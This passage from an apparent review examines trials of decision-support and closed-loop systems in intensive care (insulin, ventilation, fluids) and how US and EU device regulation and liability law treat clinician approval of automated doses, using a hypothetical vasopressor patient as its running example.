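Trials on real patients are needed to find out whether people recover better when their clinicians use such a system, which simulations that count how often clinicians catch planted errors cannot show. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) describes the clinical impact as uncertain because most studies develop models instead of testing them on current patients. The main trials concern insulin, ventilators and fluids. None tested a pump like Ms Reid's, which waits for a nurse to approve a vasopressor dose.

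### Insulin advice

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports LOGIC-2, a trial that randomised 1,550 ICU patients at three hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands. About 60% of the patients had just had heart surgery. In one group, a program called LOGIC-Insulin advised the nurse on each insulin dose and on when to take the next blood sample. The nurse had to confirm the advice and could overrule it. In the other group, nurses chose the doses themselves under the hospital's usual guidelines. Both groups in each hospital had the same glucose target.

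The main outcome was the glycaemic penalty index, on which lower scores are better. It penalises each reading outside the target range, with larger penalties for readings further from the range, and averages a patient's penalties on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Software advice | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Median glycaemic penalty index | 10.8 | 17.1 |
| Median time in target range | 67.0% | 47.1% |
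| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia (below 40 mg/dL) | 7 of 777 (0.9%) | 9 of 773 (1.2%) |
| Average time between blood samples | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Deaths within 90 days | 91 | 89 |

The software kept glucose closer to the target, and severe hypoglycaemia was no more common. But there were only 16 cases, too few to detect a modest difference in that risk. Some of the improvement may have come from taking more blood samples, about ten a day instead of eight, which lets nurses correct doses sooner.

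The benefit depended on how well each hospital already controlled glucose. With the software, the penalty index was 3.6 points lower in Leuven, whose own practice the developers had built into the program. It was 10.1 points lower in Hasselt and 15.1 points lower in Amsterdam.

Nurses overruled fewer than 2% of about 21,000 recommendations. In 147 cases they changed the dose by at least one unit an hour, and Dubois and colleagues considered only 14 of these changes justified, two of them to avoid hypoglycaemia. That is a poor record for human judgement, but it covers only the advice nurses rejected, and Dubois and colleagues do not report how many bad recommendations nurses followed.

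### Whether tighter control helped

A much larger trial, TGC-fast, used the same software to test whether tight glucose control helps patients. *Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which randomised 9,230 patients. In one group, LOGIC-Insulin guided insulin treatment towards a glucose level of 80 to 110 mg/dL, while the other group received insulin only when glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. Neither group was fed through a vein during the first week, because early intravenous feeding raises glucose and might explain why previous trials disagreed.

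The protocol *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges* (Gunst, Mebis and colleagues, 2022) let nurses overrule the software. The control group's software only alerted staff when to start or stop insulin and did not propose a dose.

Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dL with tight control and 140 without it, so the software worked as intended. Tight control did not shorten the time patients needed intensive care. Within 90 days, 10.5% of the tight-control group and 10.1% of the other group died, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severe hypoglycaemia affected 47 patients with tight control and 31 without. Severe kidney injury and one type of liver problem seemed less common with tight control, but these were secondary outcomes.

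The results of TGC-fast and LOGIC-2 don't conflict, because TGC-fast compared two glucose targets, whereas LOGIC-2 compared two ways of reaching the same target. Together they suggest that software can keep glucose closer to its target than nurses do without improving survival.

LOGIC-2 had also found a possible benefit for patients like Ms Reid. Among those who arrived with sepsis, 20% of the software group developed a new infection, compared with 33% of the others. But Dubois and colleagues tested several subgroups without correcting for the number of comparisons, and in TGC-fast new infections were about equally common in both groups.

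### An insulin pump that waits for the nurse

Unlike LOGIC-Insulin, B. Braun's Space GlucoseControl sets the pump itself after the nurse enters a glucose reading and confirms the proposed rate. This form of confirmed device action has been in routine use in European ICUs for more than a decade.

*Glucose control in intensive care* (Amrein, Kachel and colleagues, 2014) reports on 40 patients in Graz and Zurich whose glucose stayed between about 80 and 150 mg/dL for 88% of the time. Nurses overruled 59 of 3,285 recommendations, and in 54 of those cases they chose less insulin than the system proposed. Some changes were trivial, such as 0 units an hour instead of 0.6, while others were large, such as 5 instead of 15. Some nurses overruled the system simply because they felt uneasy about the proposed rate.

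One patient had severe hypoglycaemia, and the sequence of events shows how a dose can become unsafe after a reasonable approval:

1. The patient had been stable for three days, and the latest reading was 117 mg/dL. The system advised continuing at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again in four hours.
2. The nurse was uneasy and took a sample after 90 minutes. Glucose had fallen to 81.
3. The nurse didn't enter this reading, and the pump continued at the same rate.
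4. At the four-hour mark, glucose was 38.

Amrein and colleagues mainly blamed the long interval the system had proposed. They thought the system would almost certainly have advised stopping the insulin if the nurse had entered the second reading. In their view, the case shows why staff must be able to overrule the device. The case is at least as good an argument for a meter that sends its readings to the pump automatically, since the nurse had noticed the danger but the insulin kept running.

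The larger study, by Blaha and colleagues, covered 508 patients in routine care. They spent a median of 83% of the time in the same target range, and four (0.8%) had severe hypoglycaemia. Nurses accepted 99.6% of recommendations, refusing 118 of 30,332. This could mean that almost every recommendation was sound or that nurses had stopped checking them. Because severe hypoglycaemia was rare, nurses probably did not approve many large overdoses, but they could have missed smaller errors.

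Neither study had a control group, so neither can show whether the system was better than a nurse with a paper protocol or whether the nurse's approval prevented any harm. Blaha and colleagues also recruited only hospitals that already used the system and had presumably found it acceptable.

Staff opinions were mixed. Of the 170 nurses who answered Blaha and colleagues' questionnaire, 77% thought the system could help prevent mistakes, but 91% said it increased their workload. In the smaller study, glucose control was better in Zurich than in Graz, yet only 11% of the Zurich nurses who responded favoured routine use, compared with 70% in Graz. The Graz nurses had practised individually on virtual patients and already knew the pumps. In Zurich, a study nurse ran the system during the day, which may explain why control was good there even though the regular nurses disliked it.

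### Ventilator advice and driving pressure

Trials of ventilator advice often measure driving pressure, which is the pressure that stretches the lungs with each breath:

driving pressure = plateau pressure − PEEP

Plateau pressure is the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in, measured while the airflow pauses, and PEEP is the pressure that remains after the breath out. If Ms Reid's plateau pressure is 24 cmH2O and her PEEP is 10, her driving pressure is the difference, 14. Higher driving pressures are associated with more deaths, and many doctors try to keep the driving pressure below 15.

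The Beacon Caresystem, which uses a model fitted to the patient's lungs to advise on settings, has been tested in two randomised trials. The first, DeVENT, ran during the COVID-19 pandemic in three ICUs in Britain, France and Austria. Patel, Mumby and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a … decision support system*, randomised 95 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure in which fluid builds up in both lungs. Every patient was connected to Beacon, but clinicians saw its advice for only half of them.

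Driving pressure averaged 13.8 cmH2O with advice and 13.7 without. After adjustment, it was 0.3 lower with advice (plausible range 2.2 lower to 1.5 higher). This result comes from only 67 patients. Most of the others never had a suitable measurement, often because they spent much of their time on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The average was also already below 15 without advice, so Beacon had little room to improve it.

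Some secondary results favoured the advice, including better oxygenation relative to ventilator pressure while patients were breathing with support. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing many outcomes, so one or two such results could easily have arisen by chance. More patients died with advice (18 of 48, or 38%) than without it (12 of 47, or 26%). This difference could also be due to chance, and it disappeared among patients not on ECMO, but the trial was far too small to rule out harm.

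Clinicians applied only about 60% of the advice. They followed 66% of the recommendations on oxygen and PEEP but 44% of those on pressure support, the extra push that helps a patient's own breaths. When they didn't follow the advice, they usually left the settings unchanged for the next two hours. Patel and colleagues could not tell how much of the unfollowed advice clinicians had rejected and how much they had never seen.

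The second trial tested whether Beacon could get patients off the ventilator sooner (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation*). The researchers planned to recruit 274 patients at British hospitals, but the pandemic ended the trial early and they analysed 112. Patients spent a median of 10.1 days on the ventilator with advice and 9.5 days with usual care. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

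Fewer patients had low oxygen in a blood test when staff received advice (16 of 54, against 33 of 58). However, continuous monitoring found no clear difference in the time patients spent with low oxygen. Staff followed 88% of the advice, far more than in DeVENT. The trial took place before the pandemic, mostly in general ICUs, with bedside nurses as the main users and a 24-hour support line. A hospital therefore can't assume its own staff will follow a system's advice as often as staff did in a trial.

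### Alerts about driving pressure

The ALARM trial tested an alert that did not recommend a ventilator setting. *Using a clinical decision support system to reduce excess driving pressure* (Burger-Klepp, Maleczek and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which studied 472 ventilated patients at risk of ARDS in six ICUs in Vienna. The software alerted staff when median driving pressure over four hours exceeded 14 mbar (about 14 cmH2O), subject to limits on the patient's blood gases. The units also received regular reports that ranked their performance.

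The non-randomised trial compared patients treated before the hospital switched on the alerts with patients treated afterwards. The pandemic forced a gap of nearly 16 months between the two phases. Burger-Klepp and colleagues measured excess driving pressure, the average amount above 14.9 mbar, counting lower readings as zero. The excess fell from 0.28 to 0.14 mbar when patients were making some breathing effort, but barely changed when the ventilator did all the work of breathing.

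Within 28 days, 18% of patients in the alert phase died, compared with 11% in the phase before. Burger-Klepp and colleagues doubt that the alerts were responsible. More patients in the alert phase had come to intensive care with breathing problems, and the difference in mortality was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for severity of illness. Progression to ARDS, which the alerts were supposed to prevent, was also no more common. Their explanation is plausible, but because the study compared patients from different periods, the small fall in driving pressure might not be due to the alerts either.

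REALVENT, a randomised trial planned in China, will test a similar idea. It will compare real-time alerts and daily reports with standard monitoring in 208 patients, according to its protocol, *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback to improve lung-protective ventilation in patients with ARDS*. The main outcome is how often ventilation stays within protective limits, so the trial may not show whether more patients survive.

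### Prompts to give fluid

The evidence on assisted fluid management software, which prompts the anaesthetist to consider a bolus, comes from surgery. The software is meant to improve on ordinary practice. A bolus should increase the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, but Coeckelenbergh and colleagues cite research in which only 30% of the boluses that anaesthetists chose to give did so.

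In earlier studies, the software predicted the response to fluid better than clinicians did. Its use was associated with more blood pumped per beat, better flow in the smallest vessels and lower lactate. These are encouraging signs that fluid reached patients who could benefit from it, but not evidence of fewer complications.

The PEFLA trial, which was still under way in June 2025, is designed to fill that gap. All 16 hospitals begin with usual care and switch to the software in random order. The main outcome is death or a major complication, such as kidney injury or a heart attack, within 30 days of high-risk abdominal surgery. Some hospitals don't normally use the advanced monitor that runs the software, so any benefit could come partly from the monitor or from having a fluid protocol.

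### Ventilators that adjust themselves

ACTiVE, the largest trial of full automation in intensive care, tested Hamilton Medical's INTELLiVENT-ASV. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results from seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland. The trial randomised patients within an hour of starting ventilation to automatic ventilation or to ventilation that staff adjusted under a detailed protocol. Both groups followed the same rules for sedation and weaning.

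The analysis includes 1,201 of the 1,514 randomised patients. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal for intensive-care doctors, explains that the researchers excluded the others because they could not obtain written consent. The exclusions were about equally common in the two groups. The appraisal also supplies most of the secondary results in the table.

| | Closed-loop ventilation | Protocolised ventilation |
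|---|---|---|
| Median ventilator-free days by day 28 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment, mainly turning the patient face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial found no clear effect.

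Severe hypoxaemia and rescue treatment were less common with automation, but neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The correction sets a stricter standard because, if researchers test 20 outcomes that a treatment doesn't affect, one will typically look significant by chance. A ventilator that responds at once to falling oxygen could plausibly reduce hypoxaemia, so the finding deserves another trial. The automatic system also scored better on a measure of ventilation quality, but only 13% of patients had enough data to calculate it.

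ACTiVE is good evidence that, in the patients it included, a ventilator can make its own routine adjustments without an obvious increase in harm. The Bottom Line goes somewhat too far in concluding that the trial establishes the safety of closed-loop ventilation, because the results are compatible with a death rate from 14% lower to 25% higher than with conventional care. The trial also left out patients with a body mass index above 40, diseases that weaken the breathing muscles, or unreliable readings from the finger sensor that measures blood oxygen.

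The comparison group probably received better care than patients in many hospitals do. According to NEJM Clinician, a commentary service for doctors, an earlier meta-analysis found shorter ventilation with closed-loop systems, but most of its studies were small or came from ICUs with variable practices. Trials of SmartCare/PS, which automatically reduces ventilator support, have also had mixed results. Vizcaychipi and colleagues report that two trials with 144 and 92 patients found faster weaning, while two others with 102 and 300 found no overall reduction in ventilation time. Automation may help most where staff have little time to adjust ventilators or no consistent protocol, but ACTiVE did not test this.

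### Should a person still approve each change?

Defenders of the confirmation step first point to unreliable data. In the French trial of fluid boluses, anaesthetists refused about one proposal in eight because of unreliable signals. In the study by Blaha and colleagues, half of the glucose readings that the insulin system flagged as implausible were unexpectedly high. Falsely high readings are more dangerous than falsely low ones because they lead to extra insulin. Software can catch many such errors by itself, as this system did, but a slipped pressure sensor like Ms Reid's can give a plausible reading, and somebody has to look at the patient to find the mistake.

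Unusual patients are another reason to keep a person involved, mostly to screen patients before automatic treatment starts. A model that fits most people may fail for someone with a rare muscle disease, and Beacon can't calculate its advice for a patient on ECMO because it doesn't measure the oxygen that the machine adds. The ACTiVE protocol screened patients by excluding people with such muscle diseases. Unusual patients are a reason to approve every later change only if a patient can become unusual without the software detecting it, as Ms Reid could at any time by starting to bleed.

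Approval also makes a particular person answerable for each change. If Ms Reid's dose rises at two in the morning, her doctor and her family can ask the nurse why. This accountability is valuable if the nurse had time to judge the proposal and the authority to refuse it. If she approves 99.6% of proposals between other tasks, she may take the blame for decisions the software effectively made. A clinician who uses a closed-loop system is also answerable, but for choosing the system and setting its limits.

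Critics point out that waiting for approval delays treatment. In Vizcaychipi and colleagues' trial, 9% of the advice led to no change within two hours. The researchers expected some delay from a system that runs day and night, and suggested that closed-loop control might help in these situations. The much larger share of unused advice in DeVENT strengthens this argument, especially if clinicians didn't see the advice.

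Failing to use the system's advice matters only if the advice was good. Neither Beacon trial showed that following it helped patients recover, and Patel and colleagues wanted to understand why clinicians disagreed with the system before anyone let it control a ventilator. In ACTiVE, the automatic mode ran for a median of 96% of hours, which almost eliminated the delay for clinician approval, but patients had no more ventilator-free days than under a good protocol. The delay may therefore matter less for routine ventilator changes than critics suppose. These results can't be applied to vasopressors, where a delay of a few minutes can be longer than the whole warning time.

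Workload is a stronger reason to fully automate ventilators than insulin pumps. With Beacon's advice, staff changed the oxygen setting a median of 9.6 times a day, compared with 4.5 under usual care, and every change required someone to act. A closed-loop ventilator would remove that work. For insulin, much of the extra work comes from drawing blood, which a nurse must do whether or not the pump waits for approval. Removing the confirmation step would save the nurse only a brief check and a tap on the screen.

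Nurses' poor record of overruling LOGIC-Insulin may be the critics' best evidence. If nine out of ten large departures from the advice are unjustified, removing the option to overrule it might improve average glucose control. But an average can hide rare disasters, since a single justified refusal might prevent a fatal overdose, while several unjustified ones might only leave glucose slightly high. Whether to remove the option therefore depends on how serious the errors on each side are as well as how often they occur, and LOGIC-2 reports only their number.

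### The comparison nobody has made

To measure the effect of clinician approval, a trial would have to use the same algorithm in both groups and require approval in only one. None of the trials described here did this, and no published trial seems to have done so.

| Trial | One group | Other group | Why it can't isolate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIC-2 | Software advises, nurse approves | Nurse decides alone | Only one group had the algorithm |
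| DeVENT and the weaning trial | Software advises, clinician sets the ventilator | Clinician decides alone | Only one group received advice |
| ACTiVE | Ventilator adjusts itself | Clinicians follow a protocol | The method of choosing settings changed too |

Comparing results across these trials wouldn't solve the problem. DeVENT's patients all had ARDS, while many in ACTiVE were ventilated after a cardiac arrest or for a neurological problem. The systems also used different algorithms. The trials can settle only whether a particular system, with its staff and training, did better than the care it replaced.

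A trial that isolated the effect of approval would be technically feasible. Critical Care Reviews, a website about intensive-care research, describes a trial of automatic oxygen adjustment in which patients in both groups wore the device. In the control group, the device only monitored patients, and staff adjusted the oxygen by hand towards the same target. If it had shown staff in that group its proposed settings and applied them only after approval, the trial would have come close to the missing comparison between approval and full automation.

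Size would be a bigger obstacle, because severe hypoglycaemia affects about 1% of patients under the insulin systems. A trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 2%, which would make its total enrolment about three times that of LOGIC-2. A smaller trial could compare how long each change takes, how much staff time it uses and how long patients spend outside their target range. It could also have experts review the changes without knowing which group they came from, and count the unsafe ones that reached patients.

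The comparison would be most informative for a drug like Ms Reid's noradrenaline, because a delay or a wrong dose can cause harm within minutes. Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues (2024), in *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system*, have already tested automatic noradrenaline control in a randomised trial after high-risk abdominal surgery. A further trial could randomly assign patients to a controller that changes the dose on its own or to the same controller when it waits for a nurse's approval.

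## Regulation and legal responsibility

No trial has isolated the effect of the confirmation step, but regulators and courts still have to decide how much weight to give it. Device law determines what a manufacturer must show before a hospital can use the system on Ms Reid, and liability law determines who compensates her if a dose the clinician approved harms her.

### Which software the FDA regulates

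In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating patients is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that passes all four of these tests:

- **Signals:** it does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body.
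- **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result or a guideline.
- **Recommendations:** it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- **Independent review:** it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets these tests. Unlike the Act, the guidance is not binding.

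The alert about Ms Reid fails the signals test because the prediction model analyses a continuous trace from her artery. The FDA regards a single blood pressure result as medical information, but repeated measurements as a pattern. Taking the readings from her electronic record instead would not help, because the FDA also counts hourly measurements as a pattern. The table gives some of the FDA's examples.

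| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Software it regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Standard sets of orders for admission to critical care | An alert that a patient may have sepsis |
| Several options for intravenous fluid, based on daily blood tests | An alert about deterioration, based on hourly oxygen and heart rate readings |
| The risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, for planning | The risk of death in hospital, based on near real-time measurements and used to escalate care at once |

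The examples in the left column must also let the clinician review the basis for the advice.

A proposal to raise Ms Reid's noradrenaline to 0.07 also fails the recommendations test, because it is a specific treatment instruction, which the FDA distinguishes from a list of options. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software passes the other tests. This system does not pass them, so the exception does not apply.

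Under the independent-review test, FDA guidance treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA cites automation bias, which it expects to increase when someone has to act quickly. It therefore doubts the reliability of clinician review, on which AI depends when it acts through devices only after approval.

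An earlier version, dated 6 January, had moved urgency out of the recommendations test but left a stray reference to it there, as the National Law Review, a legal news site, pointed out. The FDA removed the reference three weeks later.

The Act does not mention urgency, so a manufacturer could challenge the FDA's interpretation in court. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But winning would not exempt Ms Reid's system, because it would still fail the signals test.

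### What the FDA asks of devices that act

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient and automatically adjust treatment, such as systems that change vasopressor rates in response to blood pressure. A pump that waits for a clinician's approval does not clearly fit this definition, although the guidance also discusses devices with varying levels of user involvement, so the manufacturer would have to ask the FDA how much of it applies. Following most of it would be sensible regardless, because a slipped sensor or a lost connection is dangerous even when a clinician approves each change.

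The FDA asks manufacturers to identify how the device's method differs from accepted care. One of its examples is a device that uses a single measurement where clinicians would normally assess the whole patient. Basing Ms Reid's noradrenaline dose on her blood pressure raises a similar problem. The manufacturer should also consider what happens when the patient changes position or another drug alters her response. Controlling a pump may require a more accurate sensor than monitoring does.

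Recommended protections include limits on the dose and how quickly it can change, a fallback state from which staff can safely take over, and a log of clinicians' interventions. The FDA also warns that automatic adjustments can hide a patient's deterioration. Suppose Ms Reid is bleeding slowly and the pump keeps raising her noradrenaline. Her pressure may stay above 65, so her monitor does not alarm and nobody notices that she is getting worse. The screen should therefore show how much of the drug she has received over time. This would also help when a clinician approves each change, since small increases can add up over several shifts.

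If the instructions rely on a user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA also wants the manufacturer to provide test results showing that this is an adequate protection, so an "approve" button is not enough by itself. The Imperial simulation, in which physicians stopped 83% of unsafe doses, is similar to the testing the FDA wants, but a manufacturer would need to test the nurses who will use the system and include errors that are harder to spot. The FDA accepts simulated tests but warns in its guidance that some errors may appear only in real use. The guidance does not set a minimum detection rate, so the FDA would have to judge whether 83% was good enough.

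Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission support this guidance. IEC 60601-1-8 covers the design and testing of alarm systems and treats an alert intended to control a risk as an alarm condition. IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers, including their fallback states and data logs.

The 2023 guidance gives little specific advice on machine learning. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training, show that the patients in the data resemble the intended patients, and discuss their test plans with the agency.

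### Approving updates in advance

A prediction model may need retraining as patients and treatments change. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve planned updates along with the original device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its likely effects on safety and performance. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

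The FDA guidance sets out when a change requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For Ms Reid's system, a plan for future changes might allow the manufacturer to retrain the model on data from newer patients if the retrained model passes a specified accuracy test. Removing the nurse's approval would almost certainly need a new application, because it would change what the device does.

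### European device classes and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. For classes IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or the manufacturer's quality system before the device goes on sale.

Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors vital signs is class IIb if changes in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Because bad vasopressor advice could kill Ms Reid, her system is at least class IIb and quite possibly class III.

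The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess the device, as it does for Ms Reid's system. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, notes that AI in a regulated product can also be high-risk because of how it could realistically fail, whatever the manufacturer says it is for.

Those duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the National Law Review, an amendment called the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. Cobalt, a law firm, says the new date for AI in medical devices is 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, because the technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were not ready. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

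From that date, Article 14 of the AI Act will require manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state.

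The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each treatment change, so a closed-loop pump could comply if a clinician can supervise and stop it. An approval button does not guarantee compliance either, because a nurse who sees only "0.07" and two buttons has little chance of interpreting the recommendation correctly or noticing her own bias. For Ms Reid's noradrenaline, the safe state would usually be to hold the current rate and call a nurse rather than stop the pump.

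Article 26 also requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that asks a nurse to approve doses but disciplines her for refusing them would have trouble showing that she has that authority.

### From alert to device action

Adding a recommendation or a connection to the pump changes which rules apply, even if the prediction model stays the same.

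| Arrangement for Ms Reid | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about falling pressure | A device, because it analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision | Class IIb or III |
| Open-loop advice on the dose | A device, and the specific dose is a further reason | Class IIb or III |
| Confirmed device action | A device that also controls a pump; the closed-loop guidance may apply in part | At least the pump's own class, normally IIb for a drug this hazardous |
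| Closed-loop control | A device within the closed-loop guidance | Class III if the system's own measurements largely determine treatment |

The nurse's approval does not take the system out of device regulation in either jurisdiction. In Europe, however, it might keep a system in class IIb when the same system acting alone would be in class III. The manufacturer would have to persuade a notified body that the nurse, not the software, determines the treatment. That would be difficult if nurses accepted nearly every proposal.

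Regulators may authorise a product for only a narrow use. The FDA authorised the Hypotension Prediction Index in 2018 to inform clinicians about the likelihood of low blood pressure. Under its authorised description, clinicians should not base treatment decisions on the index alone. In 2020 the agency authorised Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, the software that suggests fluid during surgery, as a new device type, the adjunctive open-loop fluid therapy recommender. Clinicians are supposed to weigh its suggestions against other information about the patient. Neither authorisation covers commands to a pump, so a hospital that connected the software to one could not rely on them.

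Language models have begun to reach the American market under similar restrictions. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, reports that the agency cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025. In the product, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol determines the result, and a clinician supervises. The clearance is therefore not a precedent for a system like VDSS, in which language models choose the ventilator settings themselves.

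### Proposals that are not yet law

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. According to Innolitics, the paper proposes rating each function by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the function acts. Independence has four levels: information that does not direct action, information that does, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Device action that a clinician must first approve seems to belong at the third level, so the FDA could ask for more evidence than it would for advice with similar consequences.

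The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in cheaper applications, favours this approach and argues that monitoring catches failures that no pre-launch study could predict. The approach looks risky for a vasopressor pump, because an error could kill the first patients before monitoring detects it.

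The FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper it introduces is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

Hospitals that build their own models could get separate rules. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. He wants Congress to pass a law creating a framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, because he thinks neither commercial device regulation nor a complete exemption suits it.

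In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of medical software and removing most of the AI Act's direct duties for medical devices. Manufacturers cannot rely on either change unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it.

### Who is liable for an approved dose

Suppose the nurse approves a noradrenaline dose of 0.07, and the extra drug delays treatment for Ms Reid's bleeding and damages her kidneys. Under American law, she could bring a claim against three main parties.

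The nurse is liable for negligence if a reasonably careful nurse would have acted differently and the mistake caused the injury. The nurse is not automatically negligent for approving a dose that turns out to be wrong, and can be negligent for refusing a dose that Ms Reid needed. A doctor who prescribed an unsuitable target or maximum dose faces the same test.

The hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, including nurses, though many American doctors are independent contractors. It can also be liable for its own negligence, such as understaffing the unit or failing to maintain the pumps.

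The manufacturer may be liable for a defective design or an inadequate warning. In many US states it can meet its duty to warn by informing the clinician, who is supposed to use that information to protect the patient. US courts have disagreed about whether software by itself counts as a product.

| What went wrong | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse approved without looking at a patient who was visibly bleeding | Against the nurse, and the hospital as her employer | Separating the harm from the dose and the harm from the bleeding |
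| The nurse had too many patients to check | Against the hospital | Showing that it should have had more staff |
| The software used a false reading that looked genuine | Against the manufacturer | Showing that a safer design was practical |
| The nurse approved 4.2 ml an hour and the pump ran at 42 | Against the maker of the pump or the software | Finding out which part failed |

FDA authorisation can block some claims against a manufacturer, depending on the type of authorisation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims about a device that the FDA cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. A manufacturer's route to market can therefore affect whether Ms Reid can sue it.

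EU countries have their own negligence laws, but they share rules on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. An injured patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so older rules will govern the systems hospitals already have. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

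### What courts have decided

No published court decision seems to concern a clinician who approved an AI recommendation that a device then carried out. Cases about other medical technology give some indication of how courts might approach such a case.

In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery argued that the confusing design of the hospital's ordering software had delayed the continuous oxygen monitoring her doctors ordered. A federal appeals court allowed her claim against the software company to proceed but did not find that the software was defective. The decision shows that a clinician's use of an ordering screen does not necessarily protect the company that designed it.

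Proving a defect can be difficult. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), a surgical robot showed error messages during an operation and the team had to finish without it. The patient lost his case against the manufacturer because he had no expert evidence that a defect had caused his injuries. Ms Reid would face a similar problem if the prediction model's formula were secret and the hospital had not kept the data behind the recommendation.

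Hospitals have their own duties when they buy medical equipment, and they need information to fulfil them. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers. The same reasoning could apply to AI that needs a clinician's approval to act, since the hospital decides who may approve doses and how many patients they look after. Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling.

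### Should the person who approved take the blame?

Critics fear that requiring a clinician's approval protects manufacturers better than it protects patients. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares the human operators of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for failures they had little control over. Lawton and colleagues (2024) warn similarly that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI errors.

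Ms Reid's nurse could be blamed whether she approves or refuses a dose. If she approves one that causes harm, the log has her name next to it, and if she refuses one that would have helped, the log shows that the software was right and she was wrong. A lawyer can study the record for weeks, but she may have had two minutes to decide while also caring for a second patient. She also could not have detected some errors, such as a false reading that matched everything she could see at the bedside.

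One argument for keeping professional responsibility with clinicians is that they may notice things the AI can't detect. A nurse may be the only person who can see blood on the sheets, and knowing that she is answerable gives her a reason to look. If approval carried no responsibility, it would be even easier to approve the AI's recommendations without checking them. Patients also need someone at the bedside who has a duty to them.

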